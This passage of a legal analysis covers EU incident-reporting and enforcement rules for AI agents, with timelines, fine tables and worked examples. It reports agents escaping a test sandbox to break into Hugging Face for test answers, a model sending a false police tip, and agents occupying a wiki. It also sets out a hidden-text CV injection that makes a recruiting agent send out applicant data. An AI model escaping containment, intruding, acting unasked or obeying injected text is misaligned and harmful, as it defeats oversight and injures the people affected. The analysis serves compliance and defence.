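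The later dates are more convincing. The recitals of the AI Omnibus require the Commission to build equivalents of several AI Act rules, including Article 73, into machinery law by 2 August 2028, to avoid a legal gap and match the start of the high-risk rules. This reasoning would make little sense if the legislature thought that incident reporting had begun two years earlier.

Article 111(2) provides a stronger argument because it exempts systems that reached the market before the "date of application of Chapter III". If that phrase refers to the chapter's postponed sections, the date is 2 December 2027, and the exemption covers every recruitment or benefits agent now on sale. Providers would then currently have no duty to report incidents involving these agents, even if Article 73 is formally in force. Other parts of Chapter III started to apply earlier, but the recitals support reading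 the phrase as a reference to the postponed sections.

The same exemption continues after the deadline. If a private employer uses a recruitment agent that has been on sale since May 2027, neither the employer nor the vendor has these reporting duties until the agent's design changes significantly. A deployer that wants the vendor to investigate and report incidents before then has to require this in the contract.

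### Testing the definition on two incidents from 2026

**The intrusion into Hugging Face.** On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and OpenAI was testing their ability to attack computer systems. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

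This incident would not have been reportable under Article 73, even if the article had clearly applied. Testing an agent's hacking skills is not a use listed in Annex III, and one of the models was not on the market. The harm was also limited. Arnold and Llerena mention no physical injury and little financial damage.

An EU deployer could face a similar event with a high-risk agent. Suppose that in 2028 an employer asks its recruitment agent to verify that an applicant worked at a hospital. The agent finds no public record, guesses a password and enters the hospital's systems. Whether the intrusion is a serious incident depends on its consequences.

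| What the agent does in the hospital's systems | Serious incident? |
|---|---|
| Reads one staff entry and leaves | Probably not under the draft, although the break-in is alarming |
| Copies the records of 40,000 patients | Probably yes, as a large-scale breach of data protection law under point (c) |
| Deletes patient records that the hospital cannot restore | Yes, under point (b), if the loss seriously disrupts the hospital |
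| Changes a medication record, and a patient becomes seriously ill | Yes, under point (a) |

In the first case, the employer may still have to suspend the agent and notify the authority of a risk. But whether an incident report is required depends on the harm, even though the same behaviour could have led to any of the four results. Arnold and Llerena criticise similar thresholds in American state laws. They argue that authorities need reports to find out whether surprising behaviour points to a larger danger, so the law should not require proof of that danger first. The Commission's concern about receiving too many minor reports is a fair reply to this argument for misdirected letters, but it is much less persuasive for an agent that guesses passwords.

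*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Detecting and reporting it took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Nobody appears to have suffered any of the harms in Article 3(49), and the event took place outside the EU. The result could be different if, in 2028, the city's benefits agent found a discrepancy in an application and reported the applicant to the police for fraud without being asked. If the police searched the applicant's home because of the report, the agent would have indirectly caused the search. If the applicant then developed a serious psychological illness, point (a) would apply. Without such an illness, the office would have to rely on point (c). The Commission's requirement of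 large scale might exclude a single search, although the wording of the Act would not.

The two-month delay would not by itself break the reporting deadline, because the 15 days run from the date somebody becomes aware of the incident. A provider that discovered on 10 September what its agent had done on 10 July would have until 25 September. The benefits office might still have breached its duty to monitor the agent. A weekly list of every outside address the agent contacted would have revealed a message to the police within days.

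### The separate duty for the most capable models

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. This applies whatever the risk class of the agents built on the model, and deployers have no duty under the article. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists limits of two days for critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. Providers then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for such models, which sets similar deadlines. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a report about agents that occupied a dormant website for two months and wrote one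 another roughly 18,000 posts on it.

It is unclear how far this duty extends to harmless misbehaviour or to models still in testing. TNW points out that nobody has shown any measurable harm from the wiki incident, and that the duties in Article 55 begin when a model is placed on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says it is an open question whether the rules cover models that escape from testing. Uuk reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Article 55 does not require the model company to inform the deployers whose agents use its model, so the benefits office should ask its vendor to pass on any warning it receives about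 the model.

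## Reporting the same event under other EU laws

If the electricity supplier's email agent sends customers' bank details to a stranger, the supplier may have to warn the national cybersecurity authority within 24 hours and notify the data protection authority within three days. These duties apply now, whatever the agent's risk class. A bank has less time under DORA, and a company that sells its own agent may have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA).

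### Who must report what, and by when

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadlines | Recipient | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The controller | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware | Data protection authority | What happened, approximate numbers of people and records, a contact, likely consequences, measures |
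| GDPR, Article 34 | The controller | A breach likely to put people at high risk | Without undue delay, with no fixed number of hours | The people affected | What happened, a contact, likely consequences and measures, in plain language |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, and some smaller ones | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption of services, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning within 24 hours and notification within 72 hours of becoming aware; final report within one month of the notification | National incident response team (CSIRT) or other competent authority | First, whether the cause may be malicious and the effects cross-border; then severity and impact; finally the cause and the measures taken |
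| DORA, Article 19 | Most financial firms | A major incident affecting information technology | First notification within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and 24 hours of becoming aware; intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notification; final report within one month of the intermediate report | Financial supervisor | First, a description and the criteria met; then the impact and measures; finally the root cause and costs |
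| CRA, Article 14 | The manufacturer | An actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning within 24 hours and notification within 72 hours of becoming aware; final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available, or one month after the notification of an incident | CSIRT and ENISA, through a shared platform | First, a warning and the countries concerned; then the product, the nature of the problem and what users can do; finally severity, impact and the fix |

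A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. It can happen without an attacker, for example when an agent emails a payslip to the wrong colleague. A wrong answer to a customer about their bill is usually not a breach if the agent was properly secured, although other GDPR rules may apply.

The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach, which EU data protection regulators take to mean reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If the agent logs an incident at 2 a.m. and nobody reads the entry until 9 a.m., the controller becomes aware at 9 a.m. at the earliest. But regulators expect controllers to detect breaches and investigate suspicions promptly, so a controller can't justify late notification by saying that nobody read the log for a month. If the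 vendor discovers the breach, it must tell the deployer without undue delay. The GDPR doesn't set a deadline in hours for this, so the contract should set one.

A controller that reports after 72 hours must explain the delay. It must also document breaches that it does not have to report. It need not notify the people affected if strong encryption made the data unreadable, or if later measures removed the high risk. If notifying them individually would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

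Member states implement NIS2 through national laws, which may be stricter than the directive. Where appropriate, an organisation must also inform the recipients of its services of a significant incident. For the electricity supplier, sending one invoice to the wrong address would not be significant, but disclosing thousands of customers' bank details probably would be, because of the possible damage to those customers, even if the electricity supply was never interrupted.

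Under DORA, a bank must send the first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A bank that takes 22 hours to classify the incident therefore has two hours left to notify. If it has good reason to classify the incident only after the first 24 hours, it must notify within four hours of doing so. DORA's reporting rules replace those of NIS2 for banks, although a member state may require banks to send the CSIRT a copy of their reports.

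### When a deployer must report as a manufacturer

The CRA's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the law's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Nannini and colleagues point out that the CRA covers standalone software that can connect to a network. A manufacturer is anyone who develops such a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge.

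The electricity supplier is therefore not a manufacturer if it builds an agent only for its own accounts department. It probably becomes one if it gives customers an app in which its agent compares tariffs, or sells the invoice agent to other utilities as software. It can also become one by reselling a vendor's agent under its own brand, or by substantially modifying an agent and supplying it to others. An agent that customers can use only through a website is harder to classify. The CRA generally treats such an agent as a service rather than a product, unless the online part is necessary for a product such as the app to work.

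The duty also covers products sold before December 2027, including an app the supplier released in 2025. But the supplier has to report only vulnerabilities that somebody has maliciously exploited. The CRA defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include an agent's tendency to obey hidden instructions, a weakness that every maker of an email agent knows about. The reporting deadline starts to run only once the supplier has reliable evidence that an attacker has used this weakness against a customer.

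The deadline for the final report fits this kind of weakness less well, because current models do not reliably separate instructions from other text and there may never be a complete fix. Under the CRA, a mitigating measure also counts, so the 14 days could start when the manufacturer releases an update that removes the agent's permission to write to outside addresses.

### Where the AI Act avoids duplicate reports

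In two cases, Article 73 of the AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to report only infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Paragraph 9 covers Annex III systems whose providers are subject to equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. Paragraph 10 covers AI in medical devices, including laboratory diagnostics. In both cases, providers report deaths, property damage and disrupted infrastructure under the other applicable EU law.

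For a bank, the exception in paragraph 9 depends on who the provider is. If the bank built its recruiting agent and uses it under its own name, it can argue that DORA already requires equivalent reports. If it bought the agent, the bank's DORA duties do not reduce what the vendor must report. Paragraph 9 also doesn't mention the deployer's separate duty to inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, so a report to the financial supervisor may not replace that notice.

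The Act does not explain "equivalent" either. DORA and NIS2 deal with failures of information systems, so an agent that gives dangerous advice while every system works as designed might cause a serious incident under the AI Act without triggering a report under DORA or NIS2. If the exception applied anyway, nobody would have to report the harm. It makes more sense to treat another law as equivalent only for harms that it requires firms to report, although the Act's wording does not clearly say so.

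### A CV that hijacks a bank's recruiting agent

Suppose a bank uses a recruiting agent that runs on its vendor's servers. The agent reads CVs, writes ratings into the applicant database and sends emails. On the evening of Monday 8 February 2027, somebody uploads a CV containing white text on a white background. The text is an instruction to send the applicant file to an outside address for "reference checks" and to reject everyone who holds a certain professional certificate. Overnight, the agent sends out the data of 1,140 applicants and rejects 64 qualified people.

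| Time | What happens at the bank | Which clock starts or stops |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 08:10 | A recruiter notices that the agent has rejected people it ranked highly on Monday | None for certain, because this could be an ordinary error |
| 08:40 | The security team finds an email with a large attachment to an unknown address and cuts off the agent's access | DORA's outer limit of 24 hours, ending at 08:40 on Wednesday |
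| 09:20 | The team confirms that the attachment contains applicants' data | The GDPR's 72 hours, ending at 09:20 on Friday |
| 11:30 | The team finds the hidden text, and the bank classifies the incident as major | DORA's four hours, ending at 15:30 |
| 15:00 | The bank sends the first DORA notification | 72 hours for the intermediate report, ending at 15:00 on Friday |
| 17:00 | The bank sends an initial breach notification to the data protection authority | The GDPR deadline is met, with details to follow |
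| Wednesday, 10:00 | The bank writes to all 1,140 applicants | Meets the duty to inform them without undue delay |
| Friday, 14:00 | The bank sends the intermediate DORA report and updates the data protection authority | One month for the final DORA report, ending on 12 March |

The bank and its supervisor could disagree about some of these times. A strict supervisor might say that the bank became aware of an incident at 08:10, when the recruiter saw the strange rejections. That would not matter here, because the four-hour limit would still expire long before the 24-hour one. It would matter if the recruiter had waited until the next day to call the security team, so recruiters need to know whom to call.

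It is more debatable whether the incident is major under DORA. Recruitment is hardly a critical banking function, and applicants are not clients. Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772, however, successful, malicious and unauthorised access to a firm's systems can be enough by itself if it may lead to data losses. The attacker obtained a file they had no right to see, which is the harm the rule is meant to cover. The bank could argue that nobody broke in, because the attacker used a public upload form and the agent used its own valid permissions. It should still report the incident as major, because it can later reclassify it as non-major but can't undo a missed deadline.

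The 64 rejections also belong in the data protection report. The hidden text made the agent replace correct ratings with false ones, which is an unlawful alteration of personal data. A report covering only the stolen file would omit the harm some applicants care about most. If no person had reviewed the rejections, the bank would also have to explain how it complied with the GDPR's limits on automated decisions.

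### What the first report can say

At 17:00 on Tuesday, the bank doesn't know who uploaded the CV, whether anyone has opened the stolen file or whether the agent sent other emails. It can still report. Article 33 of the GDPR allows controllers to supply information in phases, and DORA's three reports exist for the same reason. The first notification to the data protection authority might read:

"On 9 February 2027 at 09:20, we established that an AI recruiting agent had emailed applicants' names, addresses and CVs to an unknown outside address. About 1,140 people are affected. The agent also changed ratings and sent 64 rejections. We suspect that hidden text in a CV caused this. We cut off the agent's access at 08:40 and preserved its logs. We do not yet know whether it sent other messages. Our data protection officer is your contact, and we will send an update by Friday."

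The authority also needs to know the likely consequences, such as fraud attempts that use details from the CVs. Separating established facts from suspicions protects the bank if the suspicions are wrong. The bank should not call the event a "model error" on the first day, because the model may have behaved as usual and the cause may be the permissions the bank gave it. The supervisor's DORA form requires different details, but the bank should fill in both reports from one dated list of facts so that the two authorities do not receive conflicting numbers.

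To be useful to applicants, the letter could list the documents the agent disclosed, warn about callers who pretend to be recruiters and tell the 64 rejected people that their applications are open again.

### Containing the agent

At 08:40, the bank knows only that data is leaving its systems. It should cut off the agent's access before it tries to understand why, because each further minute could expose more people. The next steps can overlap:

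1. **Revoke the agent's credentials.** The bank withdraws the keys for the applicant database and the mailbox and ends open sessions. Pressing "pause" on the vendor's dashboard is not enough, since tasks already under way may continue.
2. **Stop what the agent has started.** The mail gateway holds unsent messages, and the vendor cancels scheduled tasks.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** The bank and the vendor preserve the logs, the agent's notes, the model version and the hidden instructions. The bank also copies the sent emails and the original CV file. Converting the CV to another format could destroy the hidden text.
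4. **Look for other damage.** The team searches earlier CVs for similar text with ordinary software. Another AI agent might obey the text it was supposed to find. The team also checks which systems have used the false ratings.
5. **Replace exposed secrets.** If the agent could read passwords or keys belonging to other systems, the bank changes them too.
6. **Repair the decisions.** Recruiters restore Monday's ratings from a backup, save a copy of the false ones, and review the 64 applications themselves.

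The bank should also ask the company that hosts the outside mailbox to block it. The request may come too late to protect the data, but the host's reply could show whether anyone downloaded the file.

Before restarting the agent, the bank needs to change the set-up that made the attack possible. According to Nannini and colleagues, guidance published by Spain's data protection authority in February 2026 includes a rule of thumb that an agent without human oversight should not simultaneously process untrusted input, have access to sensitive data and take actions affecting people. The recruiting agent did all three. The bank could let it read and rate each CV without access to other applicants' files, and have a recruiter approve every email. The bank should also upload the same hidden text to a test system and confirm that no data leaves it.

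### What would change after December 2027

In February 2027, the bank has no AI Act duty to report the attack. It should still tell the vendor the same morning, because other customers may have received the same CV.

If the attack happened in February 2028 and the high-risk rules covered the agent, the bank would also have to notify the vendor and the market surveillance authority of a serious incident, suspend the agent if continued use was risky, and keep its logs for at least six months. The vendor would have to file the formal incident report. The bank and the vendor would both be exempt if the agent was an older one whose design had not changed significantly.

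Disclosing the data of 1,140 people would probably be a serious incident, because it would be a large-scale breach of data protection law. It is less clear whether the rejections would be one. Rejecting a qualified person is unfair, but it does not automatically infringe an obligation that protects fundamental rights. If most holders of the certificate had trained abroad, however, the rejections could amount to indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. The bank would have to examine who the 64 people were, which it would not necessarily do for a DORA report or a breach notification.

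### The wider Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to reduce this duplication. In November 2025, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, NIS2 and other laws. The AI Omnibus, proposed at the same time, is now law, but the Digital Omnibus is not. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that disagreement about its content delayed a vote planned for 29 June.

The Commission proposed that firms send their reports through a single entry point run by ENISA, using harmonised templates, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Under the proposal, the GDPR deadline for reporting a breach would rise from 72 to 96 hours. Controllers would have to notify the authority only if a breach was likely to put people at high risk, which is already the threshold for informing those people. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* calls this a significant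 change because the current threshold for notifying the authority is relatively low.

The member states accepted part of this in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026. They support the 96-hour deadline, as Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) explains, but reject the single European entry point. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that each country would instead have a national entry point, alongside an EU-level information point.

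Parliament has yet to agree its position, and talks with the Council cannot begin until it does. Its members presented a first draft report in July, according to Tar's *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* (2026). The privacy campaign group noyb has since analysed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy alone (*Ranking*, 2026). By early December there was no sign of an agreed position, so deployers should keep the 72-hour deadline in their procedures.

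### Would one portal help?

The bank example illustrates the case for merging reports, because the people trying to contain the attack also had to fill in two forms about it. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* points out that existing laws often ask for similar but not identical information, on different timelines and templates, and expects a single interface to lower costs. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, welcomes the idea but considers a portal insufficient by itself and also calls for aligned deadlines and a single template.

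France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden set out their objections to a single EU reporting portal in March, in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argue that national response teams, besides collecting reports, help victims during an attack, and that smaller firms in particular have learned to trust them. In their view, an EU portal would add a layer without simplifying much for most organisations, which operate in only one or a few member states. They also warn that a database of incidents from all 27 member states would be an attractive target, and that a failure of the portal could interrupt reporting everywhere.

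The security objection is serious, because incident reports can describe weaknesses that nobody has repaired. National portals collect sensitive reports too, but a successful attack on one would expose fewer organisations. The argument about national firms is also convincing for firms like our bank, which needs one form for two authorities in the same country. A national portal could provide that, but a banking group with subsidiaries in twelve countries would gain much less from it. White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council's position includes provisions on cross-border notifications and a harmonised framework, which may reduce this disadvantage.

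The laws would still differ under either kind of portal. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the Commission's proposal keeps NIS2's thresholds, deadlines and staged reports, and mainly changes how firms submit them. Under the proposed rules, the bank would still have to notify its supervisor on Tuesday afternoon, while its deadline for notifying the data protection authority would move from Friday to Saturday morning. The bank could use one form for both notifications only if it completed the form by the earlier deadline.

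The AI Act could remain outside the system. Under a May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU (2026), the national entry points would take reports required by the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA, among others, but not those required by the AI Act or the CRA. DIGITALEUROPE wants both included. Unless the AI Act is added, a bank with a high-risk agent could still need to file a separate AI Act notice after the reform. The draft also allows 30 months from the reform's entry into force before firms start using the entry points, so they might not start until January 2030 even if the reform enters into force in July 2027.

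The higher GDPR threshold would have a more immediate effect on deployers of agents. Suppose an invoice agent sends one self-employed electrician's invoice to the wrong customer. Today, the deployer must notify the authority unless the mistake is unlikely to put the electrician at risk. Under the proposal, the deployer would normally only have to document it. This would spare authorities many trivial reports, but an agent can repeat the same small mistake at hundreds of companies, and no single company would see the pattern. The May draft keeps the duty to document every breach, so an authority could still discover the pattern if it had a reason to ask for those records.

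## What regulators can demand and what they can fine

When a bank reports that its recruiting agent has leaked applicants' files, the authorities can ask for the evidence behind the report. They can also act without a report, for example after a complaint. Data protection, cybersecurity and financial authorities have these powers now. Since 2 August 2026, authorities have been able to act under the AI Act against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules. They cannot enforce Articles 26 and 27 until 2 December 2027.

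### Who supervises a deployer

A national market surveillance authority normally supervises deployers under the AI Act, and each member state decides how many to appoint. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a reference website on the Act, lists one for Cyprus and 15 for Ireland. Italy's main authority is its cybersecurity agency, and Hungary's is a government minister. A country with several authorities must name a single point of contact. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page, this contact also serves the public, so a deployer that doesn't know which authority to write to can start there.

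*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives a much larger number because it includes the bodies that check products such as toys and lifts. Most deployers of agents will never deal with these bodies. But CMS worries that so many authorities will interpret the Act differently, which could affect a company that uses one recruitment agent in five countries. If one country restricts a system, the Commission or another country's authority can object, and the Commission then decides whether the measure is justified.

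Financial supervisors act as market surveillance authorities when a bank or insurer uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services (Article 74(6)). The financial supervisor therefore oversees a bank's credit agent, but the general market surveillance authority probably oversees its recruitment agent, since hiring staff is not a financial service. The data protection authority enforces the GDPR for both agents.

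### When the agent and its model come from one company

The AI Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems built on a model from the same provider or group. The main exceptions are AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that banks, police or border authorities provide themselves. The AI Office is also responsible for AI systems within very large online platforms or search engines. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, mentions that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so an agent built into ChatGPT falls under the AI Office on both grounds.

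The European Union extended this competence only to deployers that are the provider or belong to the provider's group, so national authorities still supervise all other deployers.

Suppose that in 2028 a bank uses an agent to assess households' loan applications. The bank bought the agent from the AI laboratory that trained its model. In April, the agent starts refusing nearly all self-employed applicants.

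| Authority | Whom it supervises here | What it might ask |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The laboratory, as provider | How did you test the agent on applicants with irregular incomes? |
| Financial supervisor | The bank, as deployer | Who could stop the agent, and when did they notice the refusals? |
| Data protection authority | The bank, as controller, and the laboratory if it processes data for the bank | Did a person make the decisions, and what did you tell applicants? |

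The financial supervisor can order the bank to stop using the agent, but it can't order the laboratory to repair it. For that, it has to send a reasoned request to the AI Office through its country's point of contact. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, and the bank could be without its agent for all that time. The AI Office can also ask the national authority to investigate on its behalf, so the bank might have to answer questions about the laboratory's compliance as well as its own.

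If a software company had instead built the agent on the laboratory's model, national authorities would normally supervise both that company and the bank. A deployer should therefore record whether the agent and its model come from the same group.

A deployer within the laboratory's group deals with the AI Office directly. The AI Office can send a simple request for information, which the deployer may decline to answer, or a formal decision, which it must follow. A false answer to either can lead to a fine. The AI Office can also order the deployer to retain data and explain how its system works. If the deployer refuses to comply with certain decisions, the AI Office can charge up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a group with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, the maximum is €5 million a day. The deployer can end an investigation by offering commitments, which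 the AI Office may make binding.

### What an authority can ask for and order

Most of a national authority's powers come from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. Article 74(1) of the AI Act extends those powers to deployers.

| Power | How the financial supervisor could use it |
|---|---|
| Request documents and data | Ask the bank for the agent's logs, its overseers' written appointments and the fundamental rights impact assessment |
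| Inspect without notice | Visit the loans department and watch employees review the agent's refusals |
| Order corrective action | Require the bank to have employees decide all applications from self-employed people |
| Act if the bank does not comply | Stop the bank from using the agent |

The authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before it issues an order, but it can skip this step in urgent cases. If it finds under Article 79 that a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, it sets a deadline of no more than 15 working days for correction. A deployer will struggle to meet that deadline if it needs three weeks to find out which model its agent uses.

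A deployer that has done nothing wrong can still lose its agent. Authorities can order a provider to recall a system, and under the Act a recall can mean disabling it for deployers who already use it. If the AI Office ordered the laboratory to recall its credit agent, every bank using it would need another way to process loans. The bank's plan for stopping the agent should therefore also cover working without it for several months.

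Authorities can also gain access to a provider's training data and, under strict conditions, its source code. CMS considers source code access disproportionate in almost all cases, because the code may be enormous, constantly changing and too difficult for most authorities to interpret. This dispute is between authorities and vendors, since deployers rarely have the code. For an agent, an authority will usually learn more about a particular refusal from the log of tool calls and permissions than from the code.

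From 2 December 2027, Article 26(12) requires deployers of high-risk systems to cooperate with the authorities. The paragraph doesn't list what cooperation includes, but a bank that ignored a request for logs would clearly break it.

Authorities can also fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. Suppose the bank writes that an employee reviews every refusal, but the log shows that one employee confirmed 200 refusals in four minutes. The reply could be misleading even if the employee clicked on each case. The bank should instead state how many refusals the employee confirmed and how long this took.

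Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. An investigation could therefore start with a complaint from a rejected applicant, an employee or a competitor. The AI Office has its own complaint tool, which according to EUbusiness covers providers under the Office's supervision. A complaint about how the bank used the agent belongs with the national authority.

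### How an equality body gets the deployer's files

An equality body cannot fine a deployer under the AI Act, but it can obtain records that help it prove discrimination under other laws. Article 77 originally let equality bodies request documents from deployers directly, but they must now go through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. If the documents don't show whether a high-risk system broke the law, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test.

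The bodies keep any powers they have under other laws. An equality body that can question companies under national discrimination law can still write to the bank directly. The bank should check which law a request relies on, because the deadline and the documents it must provide may differ.

A single channel should spare deployers some duplicate requests, but it works only if the country has named a market surveillance authority. According to the Future of Life Institute, all 27 member states had named their fundamental rights bodies in June 2026, but six had not named any market surveillance authority to receive those bodies' requests. Those six have until December 2027 to name one before the gap affects most files on high-risk agents.

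### How large the fines can be

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* page reproduces the amended Article 99. For most companies, the maximum fine is a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, it is whichever is lower. The AI Omnibus extended this gentler rule to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices.

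The table applies the rules to a bank with a turnover of €20 billion, a small mid-cap electricity supplier with a turnover of €120 million, and a staffing agency with 40 employees and a turnover of €8 million. The last two rows show the GDPR's limits, which have no lower cap for smaller companies.

| Infringement | Limits | Bank | Electricity supplier | Staffing agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice (Article 5 AI Act) | €35 million or 7% | €1.4 billion | €35 million | €560,000 |
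| Deployer's duties (Articles 26 and 50 AI Act) | €15 million or 3% | €600 million | €3.6 million | €240,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €200 million | €1.2 million | €80,000 |
| GDPR duties such as security, breach notification and the DPIA | €10 million or 2% | €400 million | €10 million | €10 million |
| GDPR principles, legal basis and people's rights | €20 million or 4% | €800 million | €20 million | €20 million |

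The electricity supplier's maximum fine for a prohibited practice is almost ten times its maximum for breaching Article 26, and equals 29% of its annual turnover. The supplier could already face a fine of this size for using an agent that detects anger in call-centre employees' voices. The staffing agency faces larger potential fines under the GDPR than under the AI Act, but fines under both laws must be proportionate, and an authority would struggle to justify fining it €20 million. If a deployer belongs to a group, authorities will probably use the group's turnover when calculating fines, as they do under the GDPR.

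Article 99(7) lists what authorities should consider when they set a fine, including:

- how many people the infringement affected and how much damage they suffered;
- whether the company acted intentionally or negligently;
- whether it reported the infringement itself, cooperated and limited the harm;
- which technical and organisational measures it had taken;
- whether another authority has already fined it for the same activity.

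A fine from the data protection authority therefore doesn't automatically rule out a second fine under the AI Act, but the second authority has to take the first into account. The bank's records of when it noticed the refusals, when it stopped the agent and how it compensated applicants could reduce the amount.

Under both the AI Act and the GDPR, member states decide whether authorities can fine public bodies. A city's benefits office might face a large fine in one country and only a warning or a corrective order in another.

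### No EU-wide maximum for a missing rights assessment

The 3% maximum fine in Article 99(4) applies to breaches of listed provisions, including Articles 26 and 50 but not Article 27, which requires the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). An authority could hardly treat a missing FRIA as a breach of Article 26, because that article does not mention the assessment.

A deployer that skips the FRIA still risks a penalty. Since July, Article 99(1) has required member states to set penalties for "any infringement" of the Act, so national law has to cover Article 27 as well. The amounts may differ by country, and a state could choose a warning for a first breach, so a deployer should check its national implementing law. If a deployer falsely tells the authority that it has done a FRIA, the fine for false information applies in every member state.

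Under Article 75c(4), the AI Office can apply the 3% maximum to any infringement by the companies it supervises, including infringements that Article 99(4) does not list. If the AI laboratory had a lending subsidiary that used the credit agent without a FRIA, the AI Office could fine it up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. An independent bank that used the same agent in the same way would face only the national penalty. The applicants would have the same reason to complain in both cases, so the difference is hard to justify. Member states could remove most of the difference by adopting the 3% maximum for Article 27.

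### Data protection fines as precedents

No authority appears to have fined a deployer under the AI Act by early December 2026. The closest precedents are GDPR decisions about older automated systems.

In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, then about €700,000. The bank used AI to analyse recorded customer service calls for signs of emotion, and used the results to decide whom to call back. It had not properly informed its customers. Its data protection impact assessment recognised a high risk but contained no effective measures to reduce it. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work would not cover an agent that analyses only customers, so the GDPR remains the main obstacle to such a system.

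The Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 over its handling of childcare benefits, partly for using applicants' nationality in a system that automatically selected risky applications. An AI agent that processes benefits applications and has access to a population register could also use nationality without being told to.

In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. Its software had rejected credit card applications from people with good credit ratings, and the company did not adequately explain the decisions when customers asked.

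These fines were far below today's legal maximums for a large bank. But each system had a fairly fixed task, so the fines don't show how an authority would treat an agent that queries a forbidden register without being told to. The deployer would probably have to explain why the agent had access to the register, since the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start.

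### Enforcement at the end of 2026

Member states were supposed to name their AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025. In its overview of 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute sorted them into three groups:

| Status in June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Had named both the market surveillance authority and the body that approves certifiers | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
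| Had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Had named neither | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Germany was late, but its implementing law took effect on 29 July and gives the Bundesnetzagentur the central role, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). Sources disagree about Denmark. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that the country had not yet named its national supervisor, but the Future of Life Institute cites a Danish law that named the Agency for Digital Government a year earlier. The specific law is better evidence, so that agency is the better starting point for a Danish deployer.

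The Act binds deployers even in countries that haven't named an authority. An authority appointed in 2027 could examine a breach of Article 50 from 2026 if the national limitation period had not expired. Once named, each authority must also have enough permanently available staff, according to the European Commission's *Article 70* page.

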